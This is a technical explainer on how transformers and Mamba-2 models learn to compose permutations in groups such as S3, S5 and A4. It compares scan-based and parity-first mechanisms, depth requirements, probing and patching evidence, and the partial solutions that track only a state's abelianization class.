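| Position | Input | Rotations | Odd inputs so far | Signed rotations | Total modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2 3) | 2 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | (1 2) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (2 3) | 2 | 4 | +2 | 1 |
| 5 | (1 2 3) | 1 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 6 | (1 3) | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | (1 3 2) | 2 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | (1 2) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

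The state is the total rotation, followed by the swap (1 2) if the number of odd inputs is odd. At position 8, two rotations and no swap give (1 3 2), which matches the scan's result. At position 6, one rotation and then the swap give (2 3).

This method needs the signs, which Li and colleagues leave out of their summary. The products (1 2 3)(1 2) = (2 3) and (1 2)(1 2 3) = (1 3) are different, but each contains one swap and one rotation, so their unsigned counts are the same.

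Liu and colleagues' construction does this in four layers. The first finds the parity at every position, the second gives each rotation its sign, the third sums the signed rotations modulo 3, and the fourth combines the parity and the sum into a group element. The second and fourth layers don't move information between positions, so a network with deeper MLPs could do the same with two layers.

Counting with attention takes care because a head computes an average rather than a sum. If a head weights all positions up to the current one equally, it divides by 10 at position 10 and by 100 at position 100. Liu and colleagues therefore put a padding token at the start to absorb the remaining attention, so that each input has weight 1/(2n) at every position, where n is the length of the list. This makes the head's output proportional to the count. In a list of 100, the padding token receives 99.5%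 of the attention at position 1 and 50% at position 100.

The MLP still has to turn the count into a remainder. In this construction it stores the remainder for every possible total, so the network gets wider as the list gets longer, although its depth stays the same. Such a network may fail on totals absent from training. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in models trained to compute parity on lists with equal numbers of 0s and 1s on average. In a random list of 100 bits, the number of 1s almost always falls between 35 and 65. When the test lists had a different proportion of 1s, accuracy dropped, which suggests that the models were counting the 1s and then looking up the parity.

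The same approach extends to every solvable group. When a group splits into two parts, as S3 does into parity and rotations, the construction needs the layers for each part plus two more. S3 therefore needs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 layers, as does A4. S4 splits into A4 and parity, so it needs 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Some solvable groups don't split this way, but Liu and colleagues prove that 3 log₂|G| layers are enough for every solvable group, where |G| is the number of elements. They also cover many automata with irreversible inputs by adding memory cells, in which a head attends to the most recent write.

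### Parity first, then a scan

The fourth algorithm combines counting with a scan. Each position stores two values, the parity of its state and the remaining information needed to identify the state. The network computes every parity in a fixed number of layers, as in the S3 method, and then builds up the second value by doubling. Li and colleagues introduced this algorithm to explain what they saw in trained models, and they deliberately leave open how the network composes the second value.

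A transformer could do this exactly once it has computed the parities. Each position inserts an extra (1 2) before its permutation if the previous state was odd, and another after it if the new state is odd. The extra swaps between neighbouring positions cancel in the product, and every modified permutation is even. In the example, s_1 is odd and s_2 is even, so the second input (2 3) becomes (1 2)(2 3) = (1 3 2). The network then scans the even permutations and multiplies the result by (1 2) wherever the parity is odd.

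For S5, this leaves a word problem in A5, which takes as many rounds of doubling as S5. Finding the parity first therefore saves no depth, but it narrows the possible answers from 120 to 60 early on. For S3, the modified permutations are all rotations, so the network could add them up directly without a scan.

### How many layers 100 permutations need

If each layer performs one round of the scan, a list of 100 permutations needs seven layers, because six rounds cover only 64 permutations and seven cover 128. Li and colleagues' default model has 12 layers, which would be enough for 4,096 permutations. It can therefore solve S5 at length 100 without contradicting the theorem that no fixed-depth transformer solves S5 at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

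Seven layers are not guaranteed to be enough for a standard transformer, though fewer could also suffice. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 33 layers for 100 permutations, and with 12 layers it handles a list of only two. But a layer with enough heads could combine four products at a time instead of two, and four such layers would handle 256 permutations.

For solvable groups, the constant-depth method may offer little advantage over the scan at these lengths. The four-layer construction for S3 is shallower than the scan only on lists of more than 16 elements, and the seven-layer construction for S4 only on lists of more than 128.

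Liu and colleagues tested what depth transformers need in practice. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random lists of length 100, and measured average accuracy over all positions. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs passed 99% at some depth. The table compares these depths with those of the constructions above, using the scan for the two non-solvable groups.

| Group | Solvable | Layers in the construction | Fewest layers reported above 99% |
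|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | yes | 4 | 5 |
| A4 | yes | 4 | 10 |
| S4 | yes | 7 | 13 |
| A5 | no | 7 | 7 |
| S5 | no | 7 | 13 |

Solvability predicts these results poorly. A5 needed fewer layers than its subgroup A4, and S4 needed as many as S5. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn because their answers carry more information for training. Group structure does seem to matter in a comparison of two solvable eight-element groups. The symmetry group of a square needed three layers, while the quaternion group needed six. The square's group splits into smaller parts, but the quaternion group's construction is more complicated because it doesn't split.

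The A5 models probably didn't run the plain two-at-a-time scan. With six layers, that scan would finish only the first 64 of the 100 positions, and guessing the rest would give an average accuracy of about 65%. The best six-layer model reached 98.8%, possibly because the task used only three elements of A5 as inputs. A first layer could look up the product of any four consecutive inputs in a table of 81 rows. The other five layers could then each double the number of inputs covered, reaching 128 positions.

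These are also the best results from unstable training. On parity, the best eight-layer model scored 99.7%, while the median was 84.9%.

Later experiments on A5 found that the usable length grows exponentially with depth, but they disagree about the rate. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, trained transformers with one to eight layers on lists of up to 128 elements. The lengths the models could handle roughly followed the rule that each extra layer doubles the length, with seven layers for a list of 100. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on lists of up to 1,024 elements and found a much higher cost. Their results fit the formula

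depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

where n is the last position at which a model was at least 95% accurate. This gives about 16 layers for a list of 100, and a length of about 55 for a 12-layer model. The formula describes what training achieved in that set-up, so it isn't a lower limit on depth.

In the same study, adding width was a poor substitute for adding depth. According to the fitted curve, widening a six-layer model from 128 to 1,024 increased the usable length only from about 9 to about 30. If the curve continued, a length of 100 would require a width of more than 800,000.

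These accuracy figures don't show which algorithm the models learned. Liu and colleagues state that they don't claim their models learned the constructions in their proofs, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) still leaves open the question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or parallel composition.

### What probes and patches should find

The algorithms differ in how many running products they have completed after each layer, so a linear probe that reads the state at every position can distinguish them. With step-by-step simulation, the probe should succeed at l + 1 positions after layer l, so its accuracy should rise linearly with depth. With the scan, it should succeed at 2^l positions, and with the constant-depth method, it should succeed at all positions from some fixed layer on.

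At the unfinished positions, the probe can do no better than chance, because with uniformly random inputs the product of the last few gives no information about the state unless it includes every input so far. After four layers of a scan on 100 elements of S3, the probe should therefore be right at 16 positions and at a sixth of the other 84, or 30% overall. If the network has already computed the parity, the probe should be right at a third of those 84, which raises the total to 44%. In S5 the corresponding totals are 16.7% and 17.4%, so a separate parity probe is much more informative there.

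Prefix patching, described in the first section, corrupts the first permutation and then restores the clean activations up to position t at one layer. The shortest prefix that recovers the correct answer shows how far the information from the first permutation has moved. In the eight-element scan, this information moves from position 1 to position 2, then to position 4, then to position 8. The required prefix is therefore one position long at the input, then two, four and eight after successive layers.

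| Algorithm | Accuracy of state probe | Accuracy of parity probe | Prefix to restore after layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation per layer | grows linearly | follows the state probe or stays at chance | l + 1 positions |
| Constant depth | jumps to 100% at a fixed layer | jumps to 100% at a fixed layer | short, then the whole list from a fixed layer |
| Scan | grows exponentially | follows the state probe or stays at chance | up to 2^l positions |
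| Parity, then scan | grows exponentially | jumps to 100% at a fixed layer | depends on the parity of the corrupted input |

The parity probe can stay at chance even when the state is known, if the network doesn't encode parity linearly.

The required prefix doubles at every layer only if the length of the list is a power of two. At length 100, a strict scan would need prefixes of 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 36 and 100 positions, from the input to layer 7. A trained network may look back by other distances or run several overlapping scans, so the pattern to look for is a prefix that grows slowly at first and then very quickly.

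For the last algorithm, the result depends on whether the corrupted permutation has the same parity as the original. If it does, only the scanned part of the state changes, and the prefix that must be restored grows as in an ordinary scan. If it doesn't, the corruption reaches the parity value at every position within the first few layers. Restoring a prefix shorter than the whole list in later layers can then correct the scanned part, but the last position still has the wrong parity. When the experimenter averages over both kinds of corruption, restoring such a prefix should recover about half of the preference for the clean answer, provided the prefix is long enough for the scan.

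## Which algorithm trained transformers learn

Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations in S3 and S5, then compared what happened inside them with what would be expected under each of the four algorithms. Some networks matched the scan, which the researchers call the associative algorithm (AA). Others matched the parity-associative algorithm (PAA), which finds parity first and the rest of the state with a scan. The researchers found no evidence of networks that composed one permutation per layer or found the whole state at constant depth.

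Both mechanisms appeared on S3 and on S5. Solvability therefore did not decide which mechanism these networks learned.

### Models and training

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models of several sizes, starting some from weights already trained on ordinary text and others from random weights. They repeated each set-up with up to 12 different orderings of the data. Each run made 20 passes through the 900,000 training lists in batches of 128, or about 140,000 updates.

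A network can't do well on the held-out lists by memorizing whole training lists. A list can start with about 207 million different sequences of four S5 elements, so a held-out list rarely shares more than its first three elements with any training list. Memorization could still explain correct answers at the first few positions. With S3, there are only 46,656 possible sequences for the first six elements, and the training lists include practically all of them.

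### Restoring and erasing activations

When Li and colleagues ran the prefix-patching test on AA networks, the prefix they had to restore to recover the clean answer grew roughly exponentially with depth. This held whether or not the corrupted answer had the same parity as the clean one.

In PAA networks, the result depended on whether the two answers had the same parity. When they did, the required prefix grew as in an AA network. When they didn't, restoring a prefix before the network had computed parity, at around layers 3 to 5, gave a prediction with the correct parity, while restoring one afterwards moved the prediction only part of the way towards the clean answer and left it with the wrong parity.

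This is strong evidence that PAA networks store parity separately. On S3, combining the corrupted list's parity with the rest of the clean list's state produces a permutation that matches neither list's answer two-thirds of the time. An AA network does not store parity separately, so it would not mix the two lists' states in this way.

Li and colleagues also set activations to zero instead of replacing them. In the early layers, erasing any single position did a lot of damage. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered were further apart, and in the last layers no single erased position mattered. They also erased stretches at the end of the list, leaving only the last position intact, and could erase longer stretches without harm in deeper layers. This fits a scan, in which the last position first combines information from its neighbours and then needs only a few results from further back.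 The published version of the study adds that the prefix-patching results varied little across 200 pairs of S3 lists.

### Reading the state and its parity

The accuracy of linear probes for the running product followed a similar curve in both types of network, rising roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Li and colleagues broke the results down by length and found that deeper layers held the products of longer lists.

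The parity probe separated the two types. In PAA networks, it read parity from the early or middle layers, well before the state probe succeeded on long lists. On S3, the state probe gave the correct answer a probability of about one third from around layer 2, as expected if the network had computed only the parity.

In some AA networks, the parity probe failed at every layer, even though the state probe recovered the full answer at the final layer. This is possible because parity need not be a linear function of the activations. Suppose the six S3 states lie at the corners of a regular hexagon, alternating between even and odd. A linear classifier can pick out any one corner, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones. In other AA networks, including a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on S3, the parity probe first succeeded at the final layer.

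Every network whose patching results matched AA also had probe results that matched AA, and the same held for PAA. This agreement is more informative than either test alone.

### Why the other two algorithms don't fit

If the default 12-layer Pythia network composed one permutation per layer, it would finish only the first 13 of 100 running products. These networks are accurate up to about length 100, so accuracy alone rules out the strict version of that algorithm. The probes also do not show the linear rise in accuracy that step-by-step composition would produce.

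The constant-depth method is a more realistic candidate on S3, where Liu and colleagues' construction needs only four layers. If a network used this method, the state would become readable at every position at the same layer. If it collected the whole list in one layer, it would also depend on every position until that layer and on none afterwards. Li and colleagues instead found that probe accuracy rose gradually and that the number of positions that mattered fell gradually. PAA networks show the constant-depth pattern only for parity.

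This comparison rules out the pure forms of the two algorithms, but a network could still take several sequential steps within a layer, or combine more than two products at a time, and show a similar exponential pattern.

### The triangular prism

Li and colleagues found that in the late layers of PAA networks trained on S3, the activations for the six states form a triangular prism. One direction separates the three even states from the three odd ones. The other two directions, perpendicular to the first, separate the states into three clusters, each with one even and one odd state, so parity and cluster together identify the state.

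All the PAA networks examined on S3 had this shape, but the pairs differed between networks. Li and colleagues suggest that each network may have learned a different way of building S3 from one swap and one rotation. In one pairing, the swap (1 2) exchanges the two states in each cluster, and a rotation moves from one cluster to the next.

The pairings themselves are weak evidence for this, because any pairing would fit the explanation. There are six ways to pair the three even states with the three odd ones, and each can be produced by applying one of S3's three swaps either before or after every even permutation. For the same reason, each cluster can always be described simply, by either where a particular cup is or which cup is in a particular position.

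S5 has 120 states, too many for three directions to separate in this way. In a PAA network trained on S5, Li and colleagues again found one direction for parity. Two others separated the states into four clusters by the position of object 1, with positions 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. Even together, parity and the exact position of object 1 leave 12 possible states, so the network must encode the rest of the answer in other directions.

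### Heads that attend to odd permutations

In the early layers of PAA networks, some attention heads attend almost exclusively to odd permutations, the only ones that change the parity. Li and colleagues call these heads parity heads. They score each head by the share of list lengths at which it gives odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones. The lengths run from 5 to 80 for S3 and 5 to 50 for S5. The table gives the three highest scores in each kind of network, averaged over 100 lists, with layers numbered from 0.

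| Network | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, PAA | 90.1% (layer 1) | 86.4% (layer 1) | 67.1% (layer 0) |
| S3, AA | 3.3% (layer 0) | 3.0% (layer 2) | 2.0% (layer 11) |
| S5, PAA | 83.6% (layer 3) | 80.6% (layer 3) | 50.3% (layer 2) |
| S5, AA | 5.9% (layer 0) | 3.8% (layer 0) | 3.2% (layer 0) |

The difference is large, but it doesn't show how the network gets from these heads to parity. Attention averages instead of adding, so the output of a head that attends only to odd permutations can't indicate how many there are unless their contributions vary, for example with position, or the head also gives some attention to other tokens. Some parity heads cover only part of the list, such as the middle or the end. Li and colleagues identify the heads from their attention patterns and don't report switching them off to see whether the network can still compute parity.

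Li and colleagues looked in AA networks for the tree that a scan would produce. Starting from the last position at the final layer, they kept only attention links whose weight was above 0.95 and among the strongest for both positions. The remaining links formed a rough tree, in which later layers connected positions that were further apart. Some links crossed or were redundant. They suspect that several trees overlap, because the network has to compute the running product at every position and can reuse results.

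### Where accuracy falls off

Accuracy stays close to perfect on lists up to about the training length, then drops steeply on longer ones. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the full state and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in AA networks. In PAA networks, parity accuracy fell below 98% at a longer length than full-state accuracy did.

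We would expect equal lengths if an AA network loses the whole state at once. Suppose its wrong answers on S3 are spread evenly over the other five permutations, two of which have the correct parity. Parity accuracy is then 98% when state accuracy is 96.7%, and in a steep drop, state accuracy falls from 98% to 96.7% over a small range of lengths. A PAA network can still track parity after it loses the rest of the state.

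AA networks also tended to generalize better to longer lists. Li and colleagues suspect that PAA networks combine the non-parity information in a brittle way, perhaps using heuristics or memorized cases. Depth may also contribute. Composing a list of 100 in pairs takes seven rounds. If a PAA network can start this scan only after computing parity, at around layers 3 to 5, a 12-layer network has only seven to nine layers left for it. An AA network can start immediately. This explanation is untested, and it would not apply if a PAA network could begin part of the scan before computing parity.

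### Two phases of training

The mechanism a network learns becomes visible early in training. Both types of network learn short lists first and then longer ones. In an AA network, state accuracy and parity accuracy improve together. A PAA network first learns parity for all 100 positions, and only then extends the range of positions where it gets the full state right. In the published version, Li and colleagues also report that AA networks tended to converge faster and to a lower loss.

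Learning parity first lowers the loss quickly. Uniform guessing on S3 gives a loss of ln 6 (1.79), and knowing the parity lowers it by ln 2 (0.69), or 39%. On S5, the same reduction is 14% of the initial loss of ln 120 (4.79). In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li suggests that networks that rely on a heuristic early in training later build it into their mechanism and generalize worse.

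Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 networks on S3, using the first 10 elements of each list, then 25, 50 and all 100. They expected this to favour AA, because parity might be less useful on short lists, but two networks learned AA and three learned PAA. All five had mastered both state and parity at the 25-element stage, so their performance there didn't reveal which mechanism each was developing. Only the AA networks could then extend what they had learned to 50 elements.

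### What decides the mechanism

Changing only the order of the training data can switch a network from AA to PAA. To compare many runs, Li and colleagues classified networks after 10,000 updates, about 7% of full training, by checking whether parity accuracy extended to longer lists than state accuracy. The proportions of AA and PAA networks are therefore based on patterns of errors, not on probing and patching each network.

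| Starting point | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or from scratch | roughly half AA, half PAA |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | mostly AA |
| Pythia, from scratch | mostly PAA |
| GPT-2 or Pythia, from scratch, after topic modelling | always AA |
| GPT-2 or Pythia, from scratch, after parity prediction | PAA |
| Pythia, pretrained on text, then parity prediction | consistently PAA |

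Pretraining on text made a large difference to Pythia but little to GPT-2, so its effect depends on the architecture. The two families differ in how they encode position, whether attention and the feedforward layer run in parallel, and whether the input and output embeddings share weights. Li and colleagues name these differences but don't test them one at a time.

The number of parameters had little effect within the range the MIT researchers tested. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning much larger models, such as GPT-4.1, would probably give similar results. This extrapolates considerably from small models, and architecture and starting weights clearly did affect the outcome.

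### Steering a network towards AA or PAA

Li and colleagues could also control which mechanism a network learned by training it on another task first. In topic modelling, the network learns to predict the next token in documents made of the six S3 tokens. Each document has its own mixture of four hidden topics, and each topic favours different tokens. In one topic, for example, a single permutation makes up about 94% of the tokens. After this training, networks that had started from random weights always learned AA on the state-tracking task. A second set of topics had the same effect.

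It isn't clear why this works. The documents contain no composed products, and the best prediction of the next token depends only on how often each token has appeared, not on their order, so a network doesn't learn to combine neighbouring permutations from this task. As a control, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next token in uniformly random documents, where the only thing to learn is that all six tokens are equally likely. This didn't change the proportions of AA and PAA, so exposure to the tokens alone is not enough. The structure of the documents seems to matter, even though it is unrelated to group multiplication.

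For the opposite intervention, Li and colleagues first trained the whole network to predict whether the running product was odd or even, then switched to predicting the full state. These networks learned PAA, which is easier to explain because they could already compute parity. Even pretrained Pythia, which otherwise tended to learn AA, learned PAA this way.

A more targeted version produced PAA just as reliably. It trains on the usual task, with an added loss that trains an early layer, such as layer 3, to make parity linearly readable. In one variant, the layer had to encode both the parity of the running product and the current permutation. These networks usually generalized better than those that only had to encode parity, possibly because a network pushed to encode parity early may lose some information about the individual permutations that it still needs for the rest of the calculation.

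These interventions show that the mechanism depends on training and not only on what the architecture can express. They don't show whether AA itself causes better generalization, because the parity task changes the network's weights in many ways, and any of these changes could affect how it handles long lists.

### How well the evidence identifies the algorithms

As Li and colleagues stress, matching an algorithm's signature doesn't prove that a network runs that algorithm. The case for PAA is stronger in one respect, because patching separates parity from the rest of the state, and parity heads suggest where the calculation begins. We still don't know how the network combines the rest of the state, and the different pairings in the S3 prism suggest that the method varies between runs.

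A direct test of the scan would check for its intermediate products. After two layers of a pairwise scan, for example, position 60 should hold the product of elements 57 to 60. The main probes test for the product of all elements up to a position, or for that product's parity, but not for products of stretches that start partway through the list. A network might pass information along in an exponentially widening pattern without composing those stretches into single group elements.

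Replacing a stretch of permutations with another that has the same product could show whether a network has composed them or only gathered them in one place. For example, (1 2)(2 3) and (1 3)(1 2) both equal (1 3 2). If the network has composed the first pair and discarded the originals, swapping in the second should leave its later activations almost unchanged. If it has only gathered them, the activations should still differ. Li and colleagues do not attempt a full circuit analysis, which would also trace how particular heads select the two factors and how the feedforward part multiplies them.

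Some later work overstates this result. *T^2MLR* (2026), which adds recurrence to the middle layers of a transformer, cites the scan as the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn for S5 and says it needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Li and colleagues' results don't establish that number, because they support exponential growth but don't fix its base.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* suggests that scan-like mechanisms may help explain why transformers fail on lengths outside their training data. This fits the steep drop in accuracy beyond length 100. On a longer list, a transformer must look further back and may need another round of composition, while a recurrent network repeats the same update.

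### Ordinary language

Li and colleagues' main task represents each permutation with one token, unlike a story or a set of instructions. In the published version, they also wrote lists of S3 permutations as English instructions. One example swaps positions 2 and 3, moves the last item to the front, and then swaps positions 1 and 2. Starting from ABC, the order becomes ACB, then BAC, then ABC again. The network had to give the final order at the last full stop.

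Both Pythia networks examined on this task again showed the exponential pattern, but pretraining had the opposite effect from the one it had with single-token permutations. In that earlier case, pretrained Pythia had mostly learned AA, and Pythia trained from scratch had mostly learned PAA. On this task, the pretrained network looked like PAA, with parity readable well before the state. In the network trained from scratch, state and parity became readable at similar rates, which is closer to AA. Whether pretraining favours AA may therefore depend on the input format.

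The pretrained network also computed the answer in much earlier layers. Li and colleagues suspect that it drew on its existing knowledge of English, and perhaps on an existing ability to track state. The patching results are less precise here because a swap takes five tokens and a rotation takes seven. Two lists with the same number of instructions can therefore have them at different token positions, so a replaced prefix may not cover the same instructions in both.

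Models not trained on permutation lists may handle everyday descriptions differently. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied three pretrained models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, on texts in which objects move between boxes. A linear probe on the last token before the answer recovered the contents of the box being asked about with close to 90% accuracy. Probing the same token for the contents of all the boxes gave less than 30% accuracy for objects mentioned in the text. The model seems to work out the contents of only the box it needs instead of maintaining a complete state.

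Transformers can learn a scan for permutations and still look back through the text for stories about boxes, because the tasks reward different strategies. In the permutation task, a network has to output the full arrangement after every element. In a story about boxes, it can find the relevant sentences after the question appears. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* lists both scans and this kind of lookup among the strategies that transformers learn.

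The training signal may matter for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained their networks with an answer at every position. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, rapidly lost the ability to track S5 when the training examples revealed the state less often.

Even with such dense training, some networks don't get past the first phase of PAA. Zhang and Li trained five four-layer transformers from scratch on S5, and all five ended up tracking only parity beyond a short initial stretch. Four rounds of pairwise composition cover 16 elements, so a scan in these networks would be limited to much shorter sequences than in Li and colleagues' 12-layer models, but four layers were enough for parity.

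## Partial solutions: tracking a class of states instead of the state

The S5 networks that tracked only parity are one case of a broader pattern. Zhang and Li trained small transformers on 13 finite groups. On groups where the order of the elements mattered, the networks predicted the full state correctly for only a short prefix. After that, they still identified the state's class but spread their predictions almost evenly over its members.

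The standard network had four layers and trained on about 19 million fresh lists of 100 elements, or twice as many for some groups. Its exact frontier, the longest prefix with at least 75% accuracy at every position, was typically only 4 elements on A4. The results below are averages over positions 17 to 100, which are beyond the frontier in most of these runs.

### Why the accuracy is 1/f

The class is an element of the group's abelianization, the largest quotient in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Each class contains as many states as the commutator subgroup has elements. For S3, S4 and S5, the class is the parity of the state.

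In A4, a state's class depends on how it moves the three ways of splitting four objects into two pairs: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. The identity and the three double swaps leave each split unchanged, while a three-object rotation moves the splits one or two steps around a loop. The class is the total number of steps modulo 3, which is the same whatever order the steps are added in. Each of the three classes contains four states.

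A correct state is always in the correct class, so

P(state right) = P(class right) × P(state right, given that the class is right)

With uniformly random inputs, all f members of a class are equally likely. A network that identifies the right class but has no information about which member is correct will pick the correct one 1/f of the time. Its state accuracy should therefore be its class accuracy divided by f, with no adjustable parameters.

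In one A4 network, Zhang and Li measured 99.96% accuracy on the class and 24.98% on the state, close to the predicted 24.99%. The table gives the range over all runs at the reported training length. SL(2,3) is the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries are integers modulo 3.

| Group | States | Class size f | 1/f | Class accuracy | State accuracy, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
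| Symmetries of a square | 8 | 2 | 50% | 99.94–99.99% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 99.89–99.92% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 99.97% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 99.95–99.98% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 99.77–99.98% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 79.36–99.99% | 1.65–1.66% |

A4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, so the difference between 1/4 and 1/8 comes from the class size alone. The formula also works when a network hasn't fully learned the class. One S5 network got parity right 79.4% of the time and the state 1.31% of the time, close to the predicted 1.32%.

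Two controls gave the expected results. In C8 (addition modulo 8), each class has one member, and the same architecture reached 99.26% accuracy on the full state. In A5, all 60 elements belong to one class, and accuracy stayed at the level of blind guessing.

The law can also apply to an infinite group, provided each class is finite. Zhang and Li tested an infinite group whose elements have two unbounded integer coordinates and a third coordinate modulo 3. The first two coordinates are running totals that identify the class, while the third depends on the order of the inputs. The networks tracked the totals almost perfectly but got the third coordinate right about one time in three.

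The formula also fits the 25% accuracy of He and colleagues' four-layer transformers on the product of A4 with addition modulo 5, where f is 4. On A5 and S5, the small networks' accuracy settled at about 1/60, which is also the limit that He and colleagues proved conditionally for constant-depth circuits. But that theorem is not needed to explain why the small networks failed, because the same pattern appears on S3, A4 and S4, which constant-depth circuits can track exactly.

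### Are the predictions really even?

A network that identifies the correct class of four states will be right a quarter of the time whether it spreads its predictions evenly over the class or confidently picks an arbitrary member. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and Li measured how far each A4 prediction was from uniform within the correct class. The average difference was 0.00023 bits, whereas a confident choice of one state would give 2 bits. Only 0.05% of the probability went to states outside the class.

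Another test grouped states together when a network gave them similar average predictions, without assuming any particular classes. In 38 of 41 saved networks, this produced exactly the classes of the abelianization. The other three networks, which had all solved much of the task, separated every state.

Linear probes on the last layer identified the class with more than 99.9% accuracy, but picked the correct member of the class only at chance (24.85% on A4, for example). However, in one network trained on the symmetries of a square, a linear probe failed to read a feature the network had learned, because the network represented it as a product of two other features.

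The networks also make an unrelated error at position 2. They have no start token, and their position encoding affects only the attention weights. If the first two elements are the same, attention averages identical vectors, so the network gives the same output at both positions. It therefore outputs g for the list g, g, although the product is g². On A4 and C8, these were the only errors on lists of two. For any group with more than one element, this architecture thus fails the word problem on some lists, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. But long random lists almost never repeat a single element throughout, so this limit doesn't explain the low accuracy at later positions.

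### What a model can know without the order

A model is order-blind if its output depends only on how often each element occurs in the list. Such a model can always find the class, because multiplying the classes in any order gives the same result. Zhang and Li proved that, for lists of three or more elements, the class is all an order-blind model can recover without error.

S3 shows why. The lists x, (1 2), (2 3) and x, (2 3), (1 2) contain the same elements, so an order-blind model must give both the same output. Their products differ:

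| x | x (1 2) (2 3) | x (2 3) (1 2) |
|---|---|---|
| e | (1 3 2) | (1 2 3) |
| (1 2 3) | e | (1 3 2) |
| (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) |
| (1 3) | (1 2) | (2 3) |

If the model always reports some property of the product correctly, that property must have the same value for both products in each row. The first two rows link all three even permutations, and the last two link all three odd ones, so parity is the only property the model could always report correctly.

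The proof for other groups uses the identity

xyz = (xzy) · (y⁻¹ z⁻¹ y z)

The factor in brackets is a commutator, so swapping y and z multiplies the product by a commutator. A suitable choice of x makes xzy any element of the group. The reported property therefore can't change when the product is multiplied by any commutator, so it must be constant on each class.

The first element, x, is necessary because with only two elements, an order-blind model can learn more than the class. In S3, for example, two equal swaps always give e and two different swaps always give a rotation, although all of these products are even.

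An order-blind model can still do better than 1/f on average, since the counts sometimes favour one member of a class. If every element in the list is e, for instance, the product must be e. Let C_t be the best accuracy that an order-blind model can reach on random lists of length t. For a finite group with uniformly random inputs, Zhang and Li proved that C_t never increases with t and that

0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1))

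For S3, the best accuracy is 63.4% on lists of three elements, 38.5% on lists of eight and 33.5% on lists of 17. Under the bound, accuracy can exceed 1/3 by at most 0.58 percentage points at length 17 and by practically nothing at length 100.

A second proof of convergence shows why the advantage disappears. The proof divides the list into blocks of a fixed length. In some blocks, different orderings of the elements produce every member of the commutator subgroup. Each of these blocks makes the product more evenly distributed over its class, and a long random list almost certainly contains many of them.

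The networks' accuracies are consistent with this limit, but that alone doesn't show that order has no effect on their outputs. To test this, Zhang and Li shuffled the elements before each prediction and measured how much the output changed, on a scale from 0 bits (no change) to 1 bit (no overlap). Across 28 networks and seven groups, the average change beyond the frontier was between 0.0012 and 0.0163 bits. Within the frontier, shuffling had a much larger effect. Order therefore affects the outputs for the first few elements and has almost no effect after that, although a test at limited lengths can't prove that the effect is exactly zero.

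### Partial solutions that use order

Some transformers retained more than the abelianization. One three-layer network, trained with a method adapted from Liu and colleagues, received only the odd permutations of S4 as inputs. It learned how the state rearranges the three ways of splitting four objects into pairs. These rearrangements form a copy of S3, which divides the 24 states into six classes of four. Since S3 isn't abelian, the network had to use the order of the inputs.

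The network's class accuracy was close to 100% up to position 20, then fell to 72% by position 100. When it chose the right class, it chose the right state 25.01% of the time, about the same as uniform guessing among four states. Shuffling changed the predicted class by 0.24 to 0.54 bits in this and two similar networks, which is a large effect.

Zhang and Li found intermediate classes like these in only five of 21 runs, including one of the three on S4. They had changed the architecture, the inputs and the training method together, so the comparison doesn't show which change allowed the networks to go beyond the abelianization.

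For some sets of inputs, counting is also enough to find the full state. In the group of symmetries of a square, if the only inputs are a quarter-turn r and a reflection s, three parities determine the state: those of the number of r's, the number of s's, and the number of r's at even positions. The lists r, s and s, r have the same total counts but different products, and the third parity distinguishes them because only s, r has an r at an even position.

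This method fails if the inputs also include the identity, e, which leaves the square unchanged. In the list s, e, r, the identity moves r from an even position to an odd one without changing the product. Adding the identity also makes the task much harder to learn. Networks trained on r and s alone learned to track the full state almost perfectly, but those trained with the identity as well stayed accurate for only 23 to 26 elements and then guessed between two states.

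A counting solution doesn't guarantee success, though. Networks given only r and s ended up near 1/2 with the architecture and training method from the main experiments. Such shortcuts may still partly explain why some groups needed so few layers in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which also used small sets of inputs.

### Mamba-2 reaches the same partial solutions

Zhang and Li also trained Mamba-2 models with about the same number of parameters as the transformers. None of the 21 runs reached 90% accuracy on the full state. At the higher of two learning rates, two of the three two-layer models for each group learned the class with more than 99% accuracy:

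| Group | Class accuracy of the two models | State accuracy, given the right class | 1/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a square | 99.85%, 99.91% | 49.91%, 49.91% | 50% |
| A4 | 99.89%, 99.86% | 25.05%, 25.05% | 25% |
| S4 | 99.97%, 99.71% | 8.35%, 8.37% | 8.33% |

The two S4 models identified the finer S3 class about a third of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing once parity is known. On the symmetries of a square, models with four layers had higher class accuracy than those with two at the lower learning rate, but accuracy within the class stayed near 1/2.

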